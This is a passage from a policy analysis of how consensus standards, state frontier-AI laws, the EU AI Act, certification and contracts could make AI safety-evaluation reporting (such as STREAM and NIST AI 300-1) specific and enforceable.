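Slow revision also gives committees a reason to choose wording that will not become outdated. ISO normally reviews a standard only every five years, and revising one takes many of the same steps as writing it. A clause that required tests to use at least 1 million tokens could be obsolete before it was published, but a clause that required developers to state their token limit would last much longer. Committees therefore have a good reason to leave out fixed values, but slow revision does little to justify not asking developers which values they used.

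### Twenty members and one clause

Even if each committee member rarely objects, a clause can still be likely to draw an objection. Suppose a committee has 20 members, and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a specific clause. The chance that nobody objects is 0.95^20, or 36%. If each member has only a 1% chance of objecting to a general clause, the chance that nobody objects is 82%. STREAM has 28 criteria. A committee that started with 28 clauses and kept only the unopposed ones would keep about 10 if the clauses were specific and about 23 if they were general.

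These probabilities are invented, and real objections are rarely independent because companies in the same business tend to dislike the same clauses. If the 20 members form four blocs of five that always agree, the specific clause passes unopposed 81% of the time and the general one 96%. The gap shrinks from 46 percentage points to 15.

The calculation also treats every objection as a veto. Suppose instead that the 20 members are national bodies voting on this one clause under the ISO/IEC thresholds, although real ballots are on whole drafts. Defeating the clause would take six votes against it, which would happen about once in 3,000 ballots. The voting rules alone therefore can't explain why a committee would drop a clause that only one or two members dislike. Whether it does depends more on how hard the chair tries to satisfy those members before the ballot.

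Members also bargain. A member might accept a clause on confidence intervals if the committee drops one on training data, which would save a specific clause that the calculation counts as lost. Other bargains keep a clause but change it from a requirement to a recommendation. The calculation excludes these changes because it counts only whether a clause survives.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

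Economists often model a standards committee as a "war of attrition". Two companies each want their own design to become the standard, but each would rather accept its rival's design than have no standard. Each holds out, hoping the other will give in first.

Suppose that winning is worth 10 units more to a company than losing, and each month of delay costs it 1 unit. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 10% chance of giving in during that month. In the simplest equilibrium, each company gives in at about that rate, and the average wait is:

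(value of winning − value of losing) / (2 × monthly cost of delay)

Here that is five months. If the stakes double to 20 units, so does the average wait.

*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee with a market in which companies commit to designs without negotiating and hope others will follow. In the model, the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard. It also does better overall, even when the delay is counted against it.

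The delay can be useful because it tends to select for quality. In *Choosing the rules for consensus standardization* (2012), Farrell and Simcoe assume that each side privately knows how good its proposal is, and in their model a side with a better proposal has more reason to hold out. But choosing a proposal at random on the first day can be better than waiting. Letting a neutral outsider break deadlocks can improve on both, even if the outsider knows nothing about the proposals' quality. The independent chairs of the EU's code of practice had a somewhat similar role, although they were experts and wrote the text themselves.

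In a war-of-attrition model, a company can only hold out or give in, but members of a real committee can also suggest a vaguer standard. *Four Paths to Compatibility* lists partial or incomplete standards among the ways out of a deadlock. Members may agree on a "framework" that covers only the points on which they can compromise, or leave options for each company to fill in. The optional fields in the NIST template look much like these options, but NIST wrote them before any committee could have deadlocked.

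### How commercial conflict slowed internet standards

The best data come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open organization that writes many of the internet's technical standards. A chair decides when a working group has reached "rough consensus", which requires agreement from well over half of the active participants. The private sector's share of participation grew from roughly 50% in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001, as the internet became commercial. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) linked the resulting conflicts to a slowdown in the IETF's work.

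The 2010 version of Simcoe's paper analyzes 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe estimated each group's commercial importance from the share of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to private-sector organizations. The paper calls this share the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

A correlation between this ratio and delay would not by itself show that conflict causes delay, because commercially important technology might also be more complicated. Simcoe therefore compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse as standards, such as experimental ideas and advice on implementation. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to fight over them. If a higher ratio goes with longer delays for standards but not for these other documents, conflict over the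 standards is a likely cause.

Standards took 774 days on average to develop, and the other documents took 595. In the main estimate, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to a standard's development relative to the comparison group. The last column of the table applies this estimate, and those from Simcoe's other methods, to a 30-point rise in participation, about what the IETF experienced in the 1990s.

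| Method | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 7.8 | 234 |
| Closely matched documents only | 6.8 | 204 |
| Comparison within working groups | 5.4 | 162 |
| Correction for drafts that change track | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards only, without the comparison group | 4.2 | 126 |

All five estimates have the same sign, but they range from about four months to a year.

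The effect was largest for applications and data transport, where companies were innovating fastest, and small or absent for some other kinds of standard. In most estimates, standards with academic or nonprofit authors took three to six months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors found it harder to make concessions that appealed to large companies. They had different goals and usually worked on only one or two standards, so they couldn't strike deals that covered several markets or committees, such as swapping patent licenses or trading support. A university or nonprofit on an AI committee could have the same problem.

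The comparison group is imperfect because some of its documents were first intended as standards. One went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before the IETF published it as informational. If the most controversial drafts tend to be published this way, the main estimate is probably too low. Such cases also show that a group can end a dispute by lowering a document's status without making its wording vaguer, much as ISO/IEC can publish a Technical Specification when a standard lacks support.

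### From delay to vagueness

Simcoe measured how long committees took, not how vague their texts were, so any conclusion about vagueness is an inference. It is a reasonable one, since members who face a long dispute over a detail can save time by leaving it out. But they could also settle the dispute and write a precise text.

Two findings about wording give the inference little support. IETF standards use words such as "must", "should" and "may" to show how binding each provision is. Simcoe found no correlation between whether the first version of a draft contained these words and how long the standard took. In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) found that the median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. As the process slowed, the number of these words per page increased until 2010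 and then leveled off.

Counting keywords is a crude way to measure specificity, because "may" counts as much as "must" and a vague sentence can contain either. The figures from McQuistin and colleagues also cover all kinds of IETF documents, including those the IETF does not endorse as standards.

Internet standards may be a poor guide to safety reports because vague wording in a communication protocol causes immediate problems. Devices may fail to connect if their makers interpret the protocol differently, whereas two AI developers can interpret "describe the evaluation" differently and both still publish their reports. A committee on documentation therefore has less reason to avoid settling disputes with vague wording, and its texts could be both quicker to write and more general.

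Researchers could study this directly. Farrell and Simcoe pointed out in 2011 that vendor options and frameworks are often visible in the published work of standards organizations. Researchers could count how many times "must" became "should" between the first draft and the published standard, and check whether this happened more in working groups with more commercial participants. Documents the IETF does not endorse could again serve as the comparison group.

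### Agreeing without the same reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another way that groups reach agreement. People who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case. Two judges may both think a defendant should win, one because of the defendant's rights and the other because of the effects on society, and neither has to persuade the other about the theory.

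People sometimes cite this idea to explain vague texts, and part of it fits. Sunstein also discusses people who accept an abstract principle, such as equality, but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. In the same way, a bank, a civil rights group and an AI company can all accept that "developers should assess significant risks" because each can decide for itself which risks are significant.

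But Sunstein was mainly interested in agreement on particulars, which suggests that a committee can sometimes agree on a specific clause more easily than on a principle. For example, a statistician, a government and a developer could all support a requirement to report the number of questions in a test, even though they would probably never agree on what safety reports are for. The statistician may want the number to calculate a confidence interval, the government to compare two models, and the developer to show that its test was bigger than a competitor's.

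### CONSORT as a counterexample

The CONSORT checklist for clinical trials came from expert consensus and is quite specific. For its 2025 revision, the organizers surveyed 317 people in three rounds and then discussed the results with 30 invited experts over two days. The revised checklist has 30 items. Among other things, trial researchers must explain how they chose the sample size and generated the random sequence that assigned patients to treatments. For each main result, they must report the effect size and its precision, for example with a 95% confidence interval. The default profile in NIST AI 300-1 makes confidence intervals optional.

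CONSORT's main checklist covers only randomized trials, which are much easier to write reporting guidance for than tests of AI models. Nearly all randomized trials have participants, treatments and outcomes. The people who run them have similar training, so a short phrase like "allocation concealment" (keeping recruiters from knowing which treatment the next patient will get) means much the same to them. People who test AI models come from machine learning, biology, cybersecurity and other fields, and they don't yet agree on what counts as adequate elicitation.

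The methods of clinical trials were also fairly settled, and there was evidence about which details mattered. In *Empirical Evidence of Bias* (1995), Kenneth Schulz and colleagues compared 250 trials and found that those with inadequate allocation concealment exaggerated the benefits of treatment by about 40%, measured by odds ratios. CONSORT first appeared the following year, so an expert who wanted it to include an item on concealment could cite a measured bias. The case for many STREAM criteria rests more on reasoning and individual examples, because nobody has run a comparable study of hundreds of AI tests.

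CONSORT is an imperfect test of formal consensus. Its organizers chose the experts, and no national body could vote against the text, so it is closer to STREAM than to an ISO/IEC standard in who controls the wording. The IETF is a better counterexample because its working groups are open to anyone and still produce detailed technical requirements. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, the standard on assurance cases, is another partial example. Consensus can clearly produce specific text on a narrow subject. Specific text is harder to agree on when the subject is broad, the methods are unsettled, and members have something to hide, and an AI documentation standard meets all three conditions.

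### The case for general text

More organizations can adopt a general standard, so it can lead to more disclosure overall. Suppose each developer discloses 20 useful details under a specific standard and 8 under a general one. If 10 developers would adopt the specific standard and 40 the general one, the general standard produces 320 details and the specific one 200. The argument for a general standard is weaker for frontier models, because only a handful of companies make them. If there are six such companies and all adopt the general standard, they disclose 48 details, fewer than the 60 that three of them would disclose under the specific one.

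General wording also avoids locking in a bad method too early. The UK's AI Security Institute found that newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones did, so a budget that seemed generous when a committee chose it could soon be too small to reveal dangerous abilities. But waiting for the science to settle can make agreement harder. Farrell and Simcoe note that standards organizations can reduce deadlocks by starting early, before companies have committed to rival designs. Frontier developers already have their own report formats and testing software, and will probably be more attached to them in five years.

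Legitimacy is perhaps the best argument for the process that produces general texts. People affected by a consensus standard have had a chance to object to it, and the committee has had to respond. Governments value this legitimacy, and US policy encourages federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards. An endorsement can matter even when nobody enforces it. According to Farrell and Simcoe, patents that companies disclosed while a standard was being written received more citations after the standards organization endorsed the technology.

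However, an open process does not guarantee broad participation. McQuistin and colleagues found that ten organizations or groups of organizations accounted for 35% of all IETF document authors in 2020, up from 26% in 2001. Only about 0.5% of authors came from Africa, and about the same share came from South America. Unlike a company, a small charity usually can't pay someone to spend three years on a standard.

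AI developers can act before a standards committee finishes its work. Farrell and Saloner found that a committee worked better in their model when members could also act on their own during the negotiations. For example, a developer could adopt STREAM now, and the committee could later see which criteria had proved practical. The drawback is that developers could choose among several texts. *Four Paths to Compatibility* describes a model by Lerner and Tirole in which companies seek approval from the friendliest organization that customers still trust. By the same logic, a developer would choose the least demanding reporting text that readers of its reports still took seriously.

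## What makes a documentation rule enforceable

Neither STREAM nor NIST AI 300-1 obliges a developer to publish anything, and a developer can ignore both without legal penalty. STREAM comes from researchers who have no power over companies, and Amironesei and Dunietz intend the NIST draft, and any ISO/IEC standard that grows out of it, for voluntary use. Either text becomes enforceable only if someone with power over the developer, such as a certifier, a regulator or a large customer, requires the developer to follow it.

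### What a certificate covers

An organization that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, hires a certification body, because ISO does not issue certificates itself. The body's auditors interview staff and examine a sample of records to check that the organization has a process for assessing risks, follows it and corrects problems. If the organization's procedure requires two people to approve each test report, an auditor can object to a missing signature.

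If both people approved a bad test, the auditor may find nothing wrong, because the process worked as the company described it. A company can therefore deserve its certificate and still be mistaken in believing that its model can't help anyone make a virus. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, such as the team that sells access to the model. Nor does it establish that the company complies with European law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the EU AI Act requires, so the Commission has requested a different standard.

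A certification scheme can be stricter than the text it builds on, without any change to that text. Someone could create a mark for safety reports that conform to NIST's default profile, fill in every subfield under Evaluation and give a 95% confidence interval for each score. The interval is optional in the profile, but a developer that left it out would not get the mark. The mark would matter only if customers or regulators cared about it, and developers that pay for certification would have a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

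### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the safety duties, and all the penalties for poor reporting, apply only to "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws would not cover a developer that trained an equally capable model with less computing than the threshold.

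The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain autonomous conduct or loss of control. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. They can use a system card for this if it contains the required information.

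Every frontier developer must include seven items in its transparency report: its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. These are easy to check but contain almost nothing about safety. Large developers must add "summaries" of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework, but the law doesn't define a summary. The California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the operative text only encourages developers to match industry best practice.

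SB 53 refers to standards just as loosely. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could arguably comply by writing:

> Each year we review new standards and adopt those we find useful.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is slightly more demanding. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" standards. The developer would probably have to explain which standards it had considered and what it did with them, but it could still reject them all. The governor signed the final text on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

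Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has California's wording on standards and adds a yearly independent audit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 also included annual audits starting in 2030, but the enacted law has none.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
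| Use of standards | Describe the developer's approach | Describe in detail how the developer handles them | Describe the developer's approach |
| Risk assessments and results | Summaries | Summaries | Summaries in machine-readable form |
| Matching best practice in reports | Encouraged | Not mentioned | Encouraged |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty for poor reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
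| Who can seek it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must generally describe and justify what they removed, and keep the full version for five years.

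### Promises and audits

Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. A researcher proposal can therefore become enforceable when a developer commits to it in its framework. For example, if a developer promised in its framework to report every chemical and biological test according to STREAM, breaking that promise would probably violate SB 53, even though no legislature has voted on STREAM.

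But the developer decides what to promise, and the penalty for breaking a promise gives it a reason to promise less. SB 53 also allows a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The Illinois audit would make broken promises easier to find. The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and reporting rules. That part of the law also bans misleading statements, so the auditor could compare a published score with the test logs. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. If the framework has no rule about confidence intervals, omitting them is unlikely to count as a deviation.

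Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and from tying payment to the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and could hire a different one the following year. The developer can also restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying for security reasons. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of the developer receiving it.

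### Harmonised standards and the EU's Code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This duty is general, but the Act provides for harmonised standards, which could make it more specific.

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission to the European standards organizations. They write the text, and the Commission reviews it and decides whether to list it in the EU's Official Journal. Once listed, the standard gives anyone who follows it a presumption of conformity with the legal duties it covers. If such a standard required a confidence interval for every score, a regulator would have to prove that a developer who followed it had not met the corresponding duty. A developer could use another method, but would have to show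 that the method was adequate.

No such standard exists for general-purpose models. The European Commission has requested standards for high-risk AI systems in ten areas, including risk management and human oversight. It is delaying standards for general-purpose models to test the Code of Practice first, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. NIST AI 300-1 could eventually become a European standard, since European bodies can adopt an international standard in full. The Commission would still have to list it, and in its present form it requires so little that meeting it could hardly show compliance with Article 55.

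For now, developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that following it doesn't bring a presumption of conformity. The benefit of signing is mostly practical. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) writes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while developers that haven't signed can expect more requests for information. Under European Commission guidance, signatories should send the AI Office their framework and model reports, and other developers should report how they intend to comply with the Act.

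The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

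It is unclear how often the AI Office will use these powers. The European Commission says "technical compliance dialogues" with developers are its first choice and expects them to continue. Christoph considers the office badly understaffed and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even so, a 1% chance of the maximum fine would cost the company in the example $15 million on average, far more than a guaranteed $1 million penalty in California.

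### A standard that outsiders can't read

The US government has also created a testing framework whose criteria are secret. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, calls for classified benchmarks of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to the model before they release it to selected "trusted partners". In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had completed the framework on time and that participation is voluntary.

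The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, which leaves nobody outside the process able to catch a mistake. The article recommends that federally funded research centers assess the evaluation standards, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

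It makes sense to keep some of this secret, because published test tasks could help attackers and developers could train their models on them. But secrecy limits how the results can be used in a safety report. If a developer wrote that the government had tested its model and found it below the threshold, readers would not know what the model had failed to do. The criteria may be more precise than STREAM's, but readers cannot check whether they are.

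### Contracts and publicity

A researcher proposal can become binding without a legislature if a customer puts it in a contract. A government agency could require a supplier's reports to earn at least half a point on every applicable STREAM criterion. The contract would name a grader and let the agency cancel if the supplier doesn't fix the gaps within 60 days. STREAM suits such a contract better than most texts because its criteria are narrow enough for a third party to apply. The customer would need enough bargaining power to get the clause accepted and a reason to want it, but a hospital that buys a chatbot for scheduling, for example, has little interest in its virology scores.

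Federal contracts could also reduce disclosure. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a secrecy clause might override a duty to publish.

Outside researchers can grade reports without anyone's permission, and have already done so using STREAM. Companies also disclosed more when they took part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. But a company that doesn't mind a low grade can keep reporting as it did before.

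Liability for misleading statements falls between publicity and law. A researcher who finds a misleading claim can tell the attorney general, but only the attorney general can seek penalties under the three state laws. Customers or investors may also have claims under consumer-protection and securities laws, which the state laws leave in place. The people most likely to know what a report left out are employees who work on the risk of serious incidents. SB 53 protects them if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law by the developer.

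This kind of liability can discourage detail, because a report with 200 factual statements gives a lawyer more to attack than a report with ten. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the risk, but a cautious legal department may still prefer the shorter report.

### One score under each route

The earlier invented sentence about the virology test was, "On a 100-question virology benchmark the model scored 55%, below our 60% threshold." The developer gives no confidence interval and no information about elicitation. In the table, we assume the developer is large enough for the state laws to apply in full.

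| Route | Who could object | Possible ground |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The certification auditor | The developer broke its own procedure for recording or reviewing tests |
| A scheme based on the NIST profile | The certifier | The interval is missing, if someone creates a scheme that requires it |
| California | The attorney general | The developer broke a promise in its framework, or the sentence is materially misleading |
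| New York, from 2027 | The attorney general | The same grounds |
| Illinois | The attorney general; also an auditor from 2028 | A misleading sentence from 2027; a broken promise in the framework from 2028 |
| EU | The AI Office | The testing was not state of the art, or the developer withheld information the office requested |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | The order's tests cover cyberattacks |
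| Contract | The customer | The report breaches a term, such as one requiring STREAM |
| Publicity | Anyone | The sentence earns about two points out of 20 under STREAM |

The omission alone would probably be lawful in the three states. The sentence summarizes a result, and no statute requires an interval, a token limit or a description of the prompts.

Now suppose the developer knew that the model had refused 20 questions and answered 69% of the others correctly. An attorney general could argue that "below our 60% threshold" misled readers about the danger, because someone who got around the refusals might score above 60%. The developer could reply that 55% was the true score and that it had reported the test in the usual way. STREAM would help the attorney general show that experts consider this information important. But Reed and colleagues found large gaps even in relatively detailed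 reports from 2025, which would help the developer argue that its omission was normal. A researcher proposal is weaker evidence of what a reasonable developer would disclose when fewer developers use it.

The AI Office could demand the prompts, the token budget and the results of every run without having to prove that the sentence was misleading, and it could test the model itself if the answers weren't enough. If the developer had signed the Code, the office could also cite its commitment to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage. Any fine would be for breaching the Act, since the Code is voluntary. According to Christoph, the Commission can also make a developer's offer to address a systemic risk legally binding, so the case might end with a promise to repeat the test properly.

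Readers of the public report might learn none of this, because the full model report goes to the AI Office, not the public. The EU route can therefore correct a bad test without giving outside researchers the details they need to check it.

### Giving specific criteria legal force

The legal duties in these examples are mostly general, and a developer can meet many of them with a short summary. STREAM's criteria are much easier to check, but a developer that ignores them breaks no law. Making a standard mandatory wouldn't necessarily help. If Illinois required every safety report to conform to the base template in NIST AI 300-1, a developer could comply by identifying its model, which its transparency report would already do.

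Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. The advocacy group also praised the version of the RAISE Act passed by New York's legislature, which barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final version dropped that rule, so the New York law is now mostly about disclosure.

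Standards with legal consequences may be harder to agree on. A possible fine raises the stakes for every company on the committee, and in the war-of-attrition model, higher stakes mean longer waits. Late standards can then delay the law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, depending partly on whether harmonised standards were ready.

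A regulator could avoid that wait by writing the criteria itself. The New York law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. For each test of a dangerous capability, the office could require developers to report the number of questions, a confidence interval, the token limit and which safeguards were active. These four items would take two sentences, and anyone could check whether a report included them.

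Developers might challenge such a rule by arguing that the power to "consider" requirements doesn't include the power to impose them. The office would also have to revise the list as testing methods changed, but it could do so without a vote of national standards bodies. It could start from STREAM's criteria, leave out those that would reveal sensitive information, and take comments from the companies that would have to comply.
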